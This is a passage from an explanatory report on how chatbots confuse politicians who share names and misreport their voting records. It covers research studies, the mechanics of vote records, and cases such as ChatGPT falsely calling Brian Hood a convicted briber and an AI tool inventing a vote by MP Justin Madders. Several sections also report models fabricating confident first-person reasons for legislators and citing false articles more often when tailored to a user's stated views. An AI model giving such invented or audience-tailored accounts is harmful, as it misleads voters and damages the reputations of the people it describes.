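All the models in these two tests are at least two years old, and there seems to be no published repeat on models from 2025 or 2026. The newer models in Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski's work kept namesakes apart well, but the researchers had designed each step to prevent confusion. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4's 21% applies to today's chatbots, or whether they still confuse namesakes.

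### How much fame matters

The Bayes example implies that a bare name will usually lead the model to its most written-about bearer. The evidence for this is mixed.

The most direct support comes from names that people share with companies. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 words, such as "Apple", "Amazon" and "Disney", that can each mean a company or something else. They first had the models sort the words into groups to see which meaning each model preferred. They then asked for facts that fitted only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth, and checked only whether the model had chosen the right meaning.

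The models chose the correct meaning 85.4% of the time when it was the one they preferred and 74.5% of the time when it was the other. Adding a hint such as "company" or "person" raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. The preferred meaning tended to be the one with more Wikipedia page views. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, none of the models interpreted "Boeing" as William Boeing, the company's founder. The model Mixtral replied that Boeing was not a person even when the question specified "a person Boeing". The models tended to interpret the question correctly for Disney and Versace, whose founders have more page views than their companies.

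Sedova and colleagues also had each model check its answers, and no model confirmed all of its own. When asked whether Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, GPT-3.5 answered no, then gave that same date as his birthday. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is therefore a weak test of whether it has the right person.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how a common fact can crowd out a rarer one phrased in nearly the same way. In one example, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, as if "singer" had not been in the question. Much of the same team introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" in an earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

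To measure the effect, they trained small models from scratch on artificial text. The text contained pairs of statements that shared most of their words but differed in one part and in the answer. The more common statement appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the rarer one. Let P be this ratio. Let R be the probability that the model wrongly gives the common answer to the rarer question, divided by the probability that it gives the common answer where that answer is right. The results followed

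R = α log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same amount to R. The formula can't hold for every ratio, since the logarithm keeps growing and a probability cannot exceed one, but it fitted the range they tested.

R also rose when the distinguishing part was short compared with the wording the statements shared. If names behave the same way, a model could easily overlook the single word "Alabama" in a long question about Mike Rogers. This is only an inference, because none of the examples involved people with the same name. The effect also grew with model size, up to 13 billion parameters, whereas larger models generally did better in Sedova and colleagues' test, so it is unclear whether name confusion should fade as models grow.

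Zhang and colleagues developed a partial remedy, software that removes a word such as "singer" from the question and compares the model's probabilities with and without it. If the probabilities barely change, the word is having too little effect, and the software gives more weight to the answers that depend on it most. On one part of their own test, this raised Mistral 7B's share of correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%. The method requires control over how the model generates text, so a voter typing into ChatGPT can't use it.

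Other results suggest that models don't simply favor the most famous person. In Chiang and Lee's test, when a biography described one person but the retrieved passages covered several, the models chose the person with the most Wikipedia views in only 45% to 55% of cases, about the rate expected from picking at random between two people.

Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist was being described. The scientists had different names, but the task resembles telling apart two Republican congressmen who both chaired committees on security. Over 2,925 questions, without web search, the error rates were:

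| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Gemini's figures may be flattering, since Gemini also helped to write the questions.

Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude with less reasoning erred in 17.4% of those cases and 34.2% of the rest. Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest that models follow strong links between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution, rather than fame itself. Lack of knowledge didn't explain most of Claude's errors, because in 61% of them it answered correctly when the researchers asked separately about the facts it needed. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles into the question, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning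 setting made no errors.

When a question gives only a name, a model will probably answer about the most written-about person who has it. Fame is a poor guide to whose record will appear in the answer once the question includes other details or a search has returned pages about several people.

### When an obscure candidate has a famous namesake

A well-known name might also make a chatbot answer when it should decline. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that a familiar name can stop the model from declining even when the model can't recall the fact. If that also happens with shared names, a chatbot would confidently answer a question about the county candidate Mike Rogers but say "I don't know" to the same question about an equally obscure candidate with an unusual name.

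Nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots confuse politicians with shared or similar names. The nearest data come from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), which tested 36 models on 4,685 people and things, including researchers, company founders, athletes and software projects. Each question included the person's role and field, to separate them from namesakes, and an instruction to reply "unknown" if the model didn't recognise them. A second model then checked whether the answer contained a specific fact that was true of that person and could not be guessed from the question.

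This system gives a zero to both a reply of "unknown" and a biography of a namesake, so the published scores can't show how often a shared name led to a false answer. Li and Shi have released the models' replies, so someone could count the biographies of the wrong person. A direct test would compare obscure politicians who have a famous namesake with equally obscure ones who don't, to see which group gets more false answers and fewer refusals.

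A shared name seems to make a person harder for models to recognise. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how often 140 models could identify 345 computer scientists and name something associated with their work. After controlling for citation counts, Li found that the models recognised 22.6% of those with common, short East Asian names and 44.6% of those with unique spellings. The comparison can't prove that shared names caused the gap, because the two groups may differ in other ways. It also doesn't show whether the models declined to answer or described someone else, which is the more important question for a voter.

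### Similar names and surnames

Voters often use only a surname. "How did Rogers vote?" could refer to any of three House members between 2003 and 2015. From 2005 the House also had Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, another Republican, whose last name differs by one letter.

Nicknames cause the opposite problem, because one person can have two names. Hal Rogers appears in many official documents as Harold Rogers. A model has to connect the two names without also connecting Harold Rogers to somebody else. In the collection built by Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, this was harder than handling identical names. When GPT-5-mini matched a name to an entry with a different name, 91 of 100 matches were right, and the other 9 attached a fact to the wrong entry. The entries covered all kinds of subjects, so the rate for politicians may differ.

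Spelling alone can mislead a model about what a name refers to. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, company, mineral, bacterium or medical syndrome. They put the names into short texts that could be about either a person or a thing, and asked 12 models to pick out the people. Detection rates were 20% to 40% lower for these names than for common American first names. Popular models mistook the surname Adomite for a substance, probably because it is spelled almost like "adamite", a mineral. The study did not test whether models confuse two people with similar names, but its results make it plausible that a model could sometimes mistake "Rodgers" for "Rogers".

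Some of the confusion may come from errors in the sources a model learns from. Li found that OpenAlex, a database of research papers, had credited some computer scientists with the citations of researchers with the same names in fields such as chemistry and medicine. A model that learns from a page with such an error can repeat it, and a chatbot that finds the page by searching can link to it as evidence.

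### Relatives in office

Relatives are harder to tell apart than strangers because they often share a state and a party as well as a surname. Bill Rogers, the older brother of Mike Rogers of Michigan, sat in the state's House of Representatives from January 2009 to December 2014, while Mike sat in the U.S. House. Throughout those six years, "Representative Rogers, a Michigan Republican" accurately described both brothers, and a voter may well not say which chamber they mean. A question about a vote on Michigan's state budget should point to Bill's record, and one about the federal budget to Mike's.

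A parent and child can share a name, a party and even a seat in Congress. Donald Payne, a Democrat, represented New Jersey's 10th congressional district until he died in March 2012. His son, Donald Payne Jr., also a Democrat, won the same seat that November and held it until his death in 2024. Many people would leave the "Jr." out of a question, so only the date of a vote reliably shows which man cast it.

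None of the tests above report results for relatives separately. The Bayes example suggests the risk of confusing them should be high, since a clue that is equally likely for both people doesn't change the odds.

### People in the same story

News stories can closely connect two people whose names have nothing in common. A model may get the story mostly right but mix up who did what.

This seems to have happened to Brian Hood, an Australian local politician. In the early 2000s Hood worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and alerted the authorities to bribes paid to foreign officials to win banknote-printing contracts. Prosecutors later charged several people, but never Hood. By early 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, and members of the public told him that ChatGPT was describing him as one of the guilty parties. It also produced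 the false claim that he had gone to prison.

ChatGPT had the right man and the right scandal but gave Hood the wrong role. No namesake was involved, so this is not name confusion in the strict sense. A likely explanation is that reports of the affair often mention Hood near words such as "bribery", "charged" and "guilty". A model that has learned to associate his name with those words, but not how they relate, can easily produce a sentence in which he is the criminal.

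A result from Li and Shi fits this explanation. The models they tested did well on famous AI systems, but on average only about one in ten recognised a given person from the long author lists of the reports on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Similarly, a model may have a great deal of information about a scandal but very little about one witness in it.

The risk is greater when people who share a name appear in the same story. In 2014, Representative Mike Rogers of Michigan chaired the House Intelligence Committee, and Admiral Mike Rogers became head of the National Security Agency. The admiral testified before the congressman's committee that November, so in reports of the hearing, one Mike Rogers questions another.

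Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and gave the company 28 days to correct the error or face a defamation suit, which would have been the first over something ChatGPT had written. He dropped the matter in early 2024, before any court ruled on it. Late that year, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". Blocking the name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but also from giving a correct account of what Hood had done or answering questions about anyone else called Brian Hood.

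## Why voting records are easy to get wrong

A chatbot can identify the right politician and still misreport her votes. Legislatures keep exact records, but each entry records a vote on one narrow question. Voters usually ask something broader, such as whether she supported a bill or a cause.

### What an official entry contains

In a roll-call vote, known as a division in the UK House of Commons, officials record each member's choice by name. Roll call 190 of the US House of Representatives in 2025 has the usual parts.

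| Part of the entry | Roll call 190 |
|---|---|
| Chamber | US House of Representatives |
| Congress and session | 119th Congress (each lasts two years), first session |
| Date | 3 July 2025 |
| Bill | H.R. 1, President Trump's tax and spending bill |
| Question | Whether to accept the Senate's amended version |
| Result | 218 to 214 in favour |
| Each member's choice | For example, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican: nay |

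The entry doesn't explain what the bill would do, list other votes on it or give anyone's reasons. The other votes matter here because Fitzpatrick voted for the House's original version of H.R. 1 on 22 May 2025, in roll call 145. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, switched the opposite way, opposing the bill in May and supporting it in July. So "Fitzpatrick voted for H.R. 1" and "Fitzpatrick voted against H.R. 1" are both true, and a good answer would give both votes with their dates.

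### Decisions with no list of names

Legislatures settle many questions without recording how each member voted. In a voice vote in the US Congress, members call out together and the presiding officer judges which side has won. In the UK House of Commons, a motion that meets little or no vocal opposition passes "on the nod". TheyWorkForYou, a website where the UK charity mySociety publishes politicians' votes, calls these decisions agreements.

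In 2019 the Commons adopted the target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 without a recorded vote, so TheyWorkForYou couldn't tell the many people who asked how their MP had voted. A chatbot should also say that no record of individual votes exists, but a model that tends to guess may well make one up.

Also, not every MP necessarily supported the target. A division takes about 15 minutes, and the opposition sometimes lets a motion through without one because it would lose anyway.

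### Procedural votes and amendments

Many recorded votes concern how a legislature will handle a bill. For example, the entry for Commons division 434 in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026) contains a motion that sets out the stages of debate on a bill and the order in which the Speaker must put the final questions. An MP could vote for that motion and still oppose the bill.

In the US Senate, a majority leader sometimes votes against ending debate on a bill he supports. When the motion is certain to fail, he votes with the winning side so that he can ask for a second vote later. A chatbot that reads only his "nay" would wrongly report that he opposed the bill.

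Amendments cause similar mistakes. Members of Congress filed hundreds of amendments to the annual defence bill in the summer of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A member may vote for an amendment that fails and then against the whole bill, or vote against an amendment and then for the bill that contains it.

Even on the final vote, a "yea" doesn't always mean that the legislator supports what the voter asked about. *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (Devasier, Mediratta and colleagues, 2025) presents software for checking claims about votes in Congress. One of its examples is the claim that Ron DeSantis, a former congressman, "voted against allowing abortions". A yea vote on a bill to ban abortion would support that claim, so the software has to work out what the bill does before it can interpret the vote.

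### Sponsors and absent members

The sponsor of a bill in Congress introduces it, and cosponsors add their names. Neither act is a vote, and most bills never get one. Devasier and colleagues collected 342,466 bills from 25 Congresses, about 13,700 per Congress. Their roll-call data covers the last 17 of those Congresses and contains 22,447 votes, about 1,300 per Congress. Even if every roll call had concerned a different bill, fewer than one bill in ten would have had a roll-call vote. A chatbot that changes "cosponsored" to "voted for" will therefore often describe a vote that never happened.

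British MPs also sign things without voting on them. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* describes a separate "Signatures" tab on each MP's page, meant to show the MP's values and interests.

Absence is easy to mistake for opposition because the official list looks the same whatever the reason an MP missed the vote. She may be ill, on parental leave, or away with permission from the whips, who manage a party's votes. The whips often "pair" her with an absent MP from the other side so that the result doesn't change. She may also stay away as a mild form of rebellion.

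Members of the US Congress can also vote "present", which is neither yes nor no. Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, did so when the House passed H.R. 1 by 215 to 214 in May 2025.

### Reused numbers and large bills

Bill numbers start again with each Congress, so a number alone doesn't identify a bill without the Congress or the year. H.R. 1 was a tax bill in 2017, an elections bill in 2019 and 2021, an energy bill in 2023, and a tax and spending bill in 2025.

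Chatbots can include the number of the Congress when they cite a bill. In 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment summary that included stray text from a chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's quotation includes the words "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)". The part in brackets makes it possible to check the reference.

A large bill can also cover dozens of subjects. A legislator who voted for a defence bill may have disliked the part that a voter asks about. Her opponents can still truthfully say that she "voted for" that part, and a chatbot may repeat the phrase without mentioning the rest of the bill.

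Voters also describe bills in words that the bills don't use. Devasier and colleagues' software identified the correct member of Congress in 97.5% of cases, but its best search method put only 16.5% of the bills behind the claims among its top ten results. The database contained only 56.8% of those bills, so no method could have found more. When a name was ambiguous, the software chose the more recent member, so it could easily confuse the two congressmen called Mike Rogers.

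British and American practice differ enough that an explanation of one can mislead a voter about the other.

| | US Congress | UK House of Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vote | Roll-call vote | Division |
| How members abstain | Vote "present" | Walk through both voting lobbies, or stay away |
| Decision without names | Voice vote or unanimous consent | Agreement "on the nod" |
| Presiding officer | The House Speaker may vote | The Speaker and three deputies vote only to break a tie |
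| Usual way to refer to a bill | Number and Congress, or title | Title and year |

British vote totals can also differ slightly between sources. Official totals exclude the tellers, the MPs who monitor the count, but TheyWorkForYou usually treats them as having voted for their own side.

### How TheyWorkForYou sums up many votes

No official entry shows whether an MP supports action on climate change. TheyWorkForYou answers such questions by selecting a set of votes on each policy and deciding which way of voting counts as support. "Scoring" votes affect the summary, and the page also lists "informative" votes, which don't.

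When choosing which votes to score, TheyWorkForYou looks for ones that use Parliament's powers, deal mostly with one policy, overlap little with other policies and are noteworthy. A motion that begins "This House regrets" usually doesn't use those powers. The site accepts that such motions can matter politically, but it stopped scoring them in 2024 and applied the change to older votes too. Julia Cushion of mySociety says the summaries also no longer include votes from opposition days, when opposition parties choose the subject.

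The site then gives the MP a score from 0 to 100, which determines the wording of the summary. Lower scores mean stronger support for the policy. An MP who scores 5 or less "consistently voted for" it, one who scores up to 15 "almost always" did, and one who scores up to 40 "generally" did. Scores between 40 and 60 count as a mixture. Higher scores use the same scale in reverse for votes against, so 95 or more means "consistently voted against". A chatbot that read a score of 90 as 90% support would get the MP's record backwards.

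The choice of votes can change the description considerably. Suppose an invented MP voted for a policy nine times and against it once, opposed three symbolic motions in its favour, and missed six votes while on sick leave. If the score is simply the percentage of counted votes that went against the policy, the results are:

| What counts | For | Against | Score | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
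| Scoring votes only, as on TheyWorkForYou | 9 | 1 | 10 | Almost always voted for |
| Scoring votes and symbolic motions | 9 | 4 | 31 | Generally voted for |
| Scoring votes, with absences as opposition | 9 | 7 | 44 | A mixture of for and against |

A chatbot that sums up a record in one sentence has to make the same choices, but the voter can't see them unless the chatbot lists the votes.

Some of TheyWorkForYou's own choices are open to question. In a few policies, it is experimenting with including agreements, which are decisions made without a recorded vote, and it credits each one to every MP in office at the time. Its climate summary includes the 2019 net zero decision this way. A chatbot relying on that summary could easily tell a voter that her MP "voted for" the target, even though no individual vote exists.

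TheyWorkForYou also compares each MP with their party's average on the same votes, because parties don't publish their voting instructions, known as the whip. The comparison usually reveals rebels, but a large rebellion moves the party average and makes each rebel look less unusual.

MPs sometimes complain that these summaries present votes as personal opinions. TheyWorkForYou replies that a reluctant vote has the same effect as an enthusiastic one. That is a good reason to publish the votes, but it doesn't justify a chatbot's claim that an MP who voted for a measure believes in it.

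### Guessing from the party line

Suppose a legislator sided with the party in 96 of 100 votes. A chatbot that always guessed the party line would get 96% of the votes right but would be wrong about all four votes against the party. Voters may care most about those four, because they distinguish the legislator from the rest of the party. If a quarter of voters' questions were about those four votes, the same guesses would be right only 75% of the time.

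The July vote on H.R. 1 is an extreme case. Every voting Democrat opposed the bill, and every voting Republican supported it except Fitzpatrick and Thomas Massie of Kentucky. Guessing by party would have given the right answer for all 432 members who voted except these two, whose votes were the most unusual.

Party loyalty is also high in the European Parliament. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that members voted with the majority of their political group 95.29% of the time on average. The language models in the study predicted votes less accurately than a rule that assigned every member their group's actual position. A chatbot's accuracy on votes therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of that rule.

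mySociety notes that British parties whip most of the substantive votes in its summaries, so MPs of the same party have similar records. Guessing an MP's vote from their party is riskier on free votes, when a party gives no instructions. MPs still tend to divide along party lines on these, but significant minorities vote against the majority of their party.

### Predicting votes without remembering them

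Language models can also use more than a party label to produce plausible votes. In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2025) had a model play 432 members of the US House. They gave it a profile of each member, with personal details, facts about the district, a list of sponsored bills and 20 past votes. The model then assessed a new bill against the member's own judgement, the district's wishes and the party leaders' position. It generated the leaders' votes first and took them into account when generating the other members' votes.

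With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the system correctly predicted 91.3% to 92.1% of votes, depending on how the researchers divided the data. To test whether the model had memorized real votes, they replaced the names and bill numbers with random numbers. Accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.8%. When they swapped the names of members with different views, accuracy was still 90.1%. Removing past votes from the profiles lowered accuracy much more, to 83.4%.

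The model was therefore mostly predicting from the profiles. The researchers compared their system with five others, but none simply guessed a party-line vote, so the study doesn't show whether the simulation did better than that guess.

The model also made up reasons on a member's behalf. It correctly predicted that one Republican would support a commemorative coin for the US Marine Corps, and gave the sensible first-person explanation that many of "my constituents" had served in the military.

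*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) ruled out recall more directly. It tested 27,770 individual choices in 47 votes held in 2024, using Meta's Llama 3 models because their training text ended before the first vote. The models received a description of the member and speeches for and against each proposal, without the speakers' names or parties.

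About 77% of the real votes were in favour, 17% against and 6% abstentions. The researchers measured success with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed votes and false predictions for each kind of vote. Always predicting a vote in favour scored 0.666. The best model scored 0.793, but it almost never predicted an abstention. For the centrist and left-of-centre groups, most of its errors involved members who broke with their group.

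A smaller model scored 0.681 when it had only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full description. With the name alone, it did barely better than always predicting "for", and most of the gain came from adding the party.

Across all the models, 87.1% of predictions were the same in three separate runs, so getting the same answer in several chats doesn't prove that a chatbot has memorized a vote.

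Kreutner and colleagues also warn that some of the models' explanations used true details from a politician's life to argue for a position the politician had not taken. A voter could find such an answer more convincing than a bare "yes" or "no".

Chatbots can also imitate the official reasons for a bill while getting details wrong. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the details of 15 Romanian law proposals and asked for the likely official justification. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.64 out of 5 for overall similarity to the real document but 4.09 for factual agreement, and some of its answers contained invented article numbers and wrong dates. Other language models did the scoring, so the exact figures are less reliable. All six models did well on routine proposals, such as those that adopt EU rules, but gave plausible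 but unfounded reasons for politically unusual ones.

### The Justin Madders case

On 16 December 2025 the Labour MP Justin Madders told the Commons about a false account of his record. Someone had claimed the week before that he had spoken and voted for digital ID, a government plan for electronic identity documents, in a debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs. Madders traced the claim to "Google AI", according to his speech in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025), which reproduces Hansard, the official report of debates.

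He pointed out that MPs don't usually vote in Westminster Hall, and that he had been speaking in the main chamber at the time on the Employment Rights Bill. Other records support him. Parallel Parliament's *Digital ID Debate* (2025) dates the debate to 8 December and states that nobody may call a vote on the topic of a Westminster Hall debate. Westminster Brief, another site that republishes debates, gives the motion as only "That this House has considered e-petition 730194 relating to digital ID", so agreeing to it would not have meant supporting digital ID. Westminster Brief's *Business of the House* (2025) lists the Employment Rights Bill on the main chamber's agenda for the same day.

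Madders didn't specify which Google product he meant. "Google AI" could refer to the AI summaries in Google's search results or to the Gemini chatbot, among others. Google doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

The cause of the error is also unclear. The software may have guessed from his party, since a Labour government was proposing digital ID. Party would have been a poor guide, because the Labour MP Rachael Maskell spoke against the plan in the same debate. Or the software may have confused two debates held on the same day, one in the main chamber and one in Westminster Hall (Hansard, 2025). Nobody outside Google can tell without the user's question and the pages the software read.

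Madders asked how he could correct the record, and whether the House could advise technology companies to treat Hansard as the authoritative source on MPs' positions. Caroline Nokes, the deputy speaker in the chair, replied that outside AI services were not a matter for her, but that he had now put his accurate position on the record. Voters who trust the AI answer may never see his correction in Hansard.

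### The lack of direct tests

No large study seems to have asked chatbots how named legislators voted and checked the answers against official records. The closest is a small experiment in which Devasier and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to rate 79 claims about votes in Congress without looking anything up. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated the claims.

GPT-4o gave the same rating as PolitiFact in only 4.4% of cases. A different rating doesn't necessarily mean the model got the vote wrong, because PolitiFact's ratings depend on context as well as on the vote, and include "half true" and "mostly false". Random guessing among the five ratings would match about 20% of the time, so the low score probably reflects something besides poor memory, such as the way the model approached the task. No whole number of claims out of 79 gives 4.4%, so the researchers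 may have scored a smaller set.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) measures models' political leanings by comparing their own choices on 15,765 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments with the votes of political parties. It doesn't test whether the models know how anyone voted.

A chatbot can be built to look up votes instead of relying on memory. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes CongressRA, a research assistant whose language model can retrieve individual roll-call votes and get details of bills and members from Congress's website. The model then doesn't have to guess a vote, but it still has to retrieve the right one. For Fitzpatrick and H.R. 1, it would have to find both the May and July votes.

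## What changes when the chatbot searches the web

Searching the web lets a chatbot look up a vote that is missing from the model's memory, but it also adds steps between the question and the answer. The chatbot decides to search, rewrites the question as a query, receives a ranked list of pages, reads extracts, writes an answer and attaches links. An error at any of these steps can give the voter a wrong answer that still has a link beside it.

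### From the question to a query

A search can only help if the chatbot runs one, and otherwise the chatbot has only its memory to go on. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic describes asking two of its models more than 600 questions about the midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The test didn't check whether the answers were right. All three sample questions that Anthropic published mention 2026, which is an obvious cue to search. A question about how a senator voted in 2013 has no such cue, so models may search less often when asked about voting records.

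When a chatbot rewrites a voter's question as a search query, it can fill in details the voter left out, such as the member's name, the bill number and the year, but it can get them wrong. Suppose a Michigan voter asks how Mike Rogers voted on the farm bill in 2013, and the chatbot adds "Alabama" to the query. The pages it finds may all be accurate but describe the Alabama congressman of the same name.

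### Which pages the model receives

The search engine ranks pages and returns the top few to the model, commonly as a title, a web address and a short extract. Nick Hagar copied this format for an experiment in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), using the first 40 words of each page as the extract. The model can then open a page to read more. If it doesn't, it may see "voted against" but not that the vote was on an amendment.

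Searching the web gives the model facts that its memory lacks, but the answer then depends on whichever pages rank highly. Washington Post reporters asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county, and Schaul and Duncan describe one false answer in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026). For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited myvotega.com, a website that labels much of its content as AI-generated, and repeated the site's error of putting the county in the wrong congressional district. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, called it "a small beta site" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. He has since corrected the district.

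A wrong district leads to other errors because the district determines which candidates the voter sees and whose voting record the chatbot looks up. Schaul and Duncan don't establish whether AI made the original mistake. If it did, one model's error reached another model's answer through a website.

The chatbots also relied heavily on theballotbrief.com, a site made largely by AI tools. Its founder told the Post it draws on official government sources. Even reputable sources don't guarantee a correct answer. Amazon said its assistant Alexa is designed to use established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, yet Alexa wrongly listed Senator Chuck Schumer's seat as up for election in 2026.

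### How saved notes about the user change the sources

A chatbot can show two voters different sources even when their searches return the same pages. Hagar measured this with TRACE, software for testing how an AI system's instructions, tools and saved notes affect its behaviour. For each of five questions about the midterms, he used a fixed list of ten search results. Three each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory.

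Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question, with and without a short note about the user. Over 3,000 trials, the notes had these average effects:

| Saved note | Effect on the sources in the answer |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | That publisher appeared among the first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often |
| Identifies as a Republican | The first three sources shifted right, as if one left-leaning source had given way to a right-leaning one in every fifth answer |
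| Identifies as a Democrat | A small shift to the left that could be due to chance |
| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election | A shift to the right about as large as for Republicans, and 6.3 points more answers citing the false article |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable effect |

Individual models differed widely from the 6.3-point average. With the note about distrust, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false articles in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited them slightly less often with the note, and the three OpenAI models never cited them. An answer may cite an article in order to reject it, so these citations are not necessarily endorsements. But one of the five questions was about Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who beat Mike Rogers in Michigan, and the false article listed for that question attributed to him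 views about the 9/11 attacks that he did not hold.

Hagar's experiment measured which sources the models cited, not whether their answers were true, and none of the questions concerned a voting record. Which of two reliable newspapers a model cites should matter less for a recorded vote, which both can report correctly, than for a question about recent stories that might hurt a candidate. The effect could also be larger in everyday use, because a saved note could change the wording of a search on the open web and bring back different pages. In the experiment, every query about a question returned the same ten pages.

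### A postponed hearing that chatbots reported as held

A web search can correct a chatbot's outdated information only if the pages it finds are up to date. A subcommittee of the US House had scheduled a hearing on public access to legislative data for 1 July 2026. The day before, the House cancelled its votes, members left town, and the hearing was called off. Google's AI answer still described the hearing in the past tense and named the witnesses. Marci Harris, a former congressional staffer who heads the civic technology company POPVOX, writes in *When Congress Hallucinates* (2026) that she then asked another leading AI tool with web access and got the same false answer, that the hearing had taken place.

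Both tools used reputable pages. The day before the scheduled hearing, C-SPAN, the network that broadcasts Congress, had automatically published a page titled "Library of Congress Adviser Testifies". The committee's website still listed the original date on 7 July. The House clerk's staff had uploaded a notice of the postponement at 5:02 p.m. the day before the scheduled hearing, but to a separate document site, behind a "view more" link and a download button that search engines can't follow.

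Daniel Schuman, who campaigned for years for open committee data, corrected Harris on one point. The underlying file did have a direct web address, and Congress's data service for programmers showed a new date of 21 July. Harris replied that the page didn't show the address and that the data service requires registration.

Harris argues that the AI did not hallucinate, because it accurately summarised a false official record. This is reasonable for the C-SPAN page, which described testimony that nobody gave, but the committee's calendar listing showed only that someone had planned a hearing. The chatbots could have reported the planned hearing and added that they had found no recording. Legislatures also postpone votes, so a chatbot could similarly report a scheduled vote on a bill as one that took place.

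### Photographs of the wrong woman

A chatbot can also show photographs of the wrong person under a candidate's name. Honieh Barzegari was a New Democratic Party candidate in British Columbia's provincial election in October 2026. Days before the vote, she learned that ChatGPT was presenting photographs of other women as her. She and her friends, some of them abroad, then asked ChatGPT who was running in her district, West Vancouver-Capilano. Jäger reports in *Candidate warns voters not to rely on AI for election info* (2026) that they received numerous pictures, none of them of her and some possibly AI-generated.

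None of these women was reported to share Barzegari's name, so this seems to be a different problem from the confusion between congressmen called Mike Rogers. Photographs of Barzegari were easy to find, including one on her party's website. She told ChatGPT to use that one, but it still didn't.

A possible clue is that, in the same answers, ChatGPT showed a picture of the OneBC party's leader, Dallas Brodie, for Naomi Chocyk, one of its candidates. Brodie's picture probably appears on many pages that mention OneBC candidates, and the software may take an image from a page about the candidate without checking who is in it. This is a guess, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained either error.

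Grok, Claude and Gemini answered the same question accurately, so the fault probably lay in how ChatGPT finds or selects images. Jäger doesn't say whether the other chatbots showed photographs. If they gave only names, their answers aren't evidence that they choose images any better. ChatGPT was still showing the wrong picture on 22 October, two days after Barzegari posted a video about it.

### Writing from clear, missing and conflicting evidence

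After the search, the model writes an answer from the pages it found. It can make up for some flaws in the results by ignoring irrelevant pages and pointing out where sources disagree. It can also introduce errors by combining pages about different people with the same name, as described earlier, or by presenting weak evidence as conclusive.

With an ordinary chatbot, it is hard to tell whether the search or the writing caused an error. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, left out the search and gave three models prepared evidence instead. The questions asked for a party's position on a policy, such as military support for Ukraine. The evidence was based on the parties' own explanations in official voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash had these average scores for Germany:

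| Evidence the models received | Score |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the party's position | 97% |
| The same statement among four similar but irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of 97% |
| An opposing party's position under this party's name | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No evidence | 86% |
| A statement too vague to reveal the position | 85% |
| The party's position and a conflicting one | 80% |

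Three other models checked each answer against up to 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it captured the party's position, added unsupported claims, criticised the party or stated the limits of the evidence. Fixed rules then turned the majority reply to each question into a pass or a fail, depending on the evidence. For example, a definite answer counted as good only when the evidence was clear. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right.

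The score is the average of the pass rates for faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality, and calibration, which here means expressing the right amount of confidence. Impartiality was about 98% overall, which raises the averages. If it was also 98% when the evidence conflicted, faithfulness and calibration averaged only 71% in those cases.

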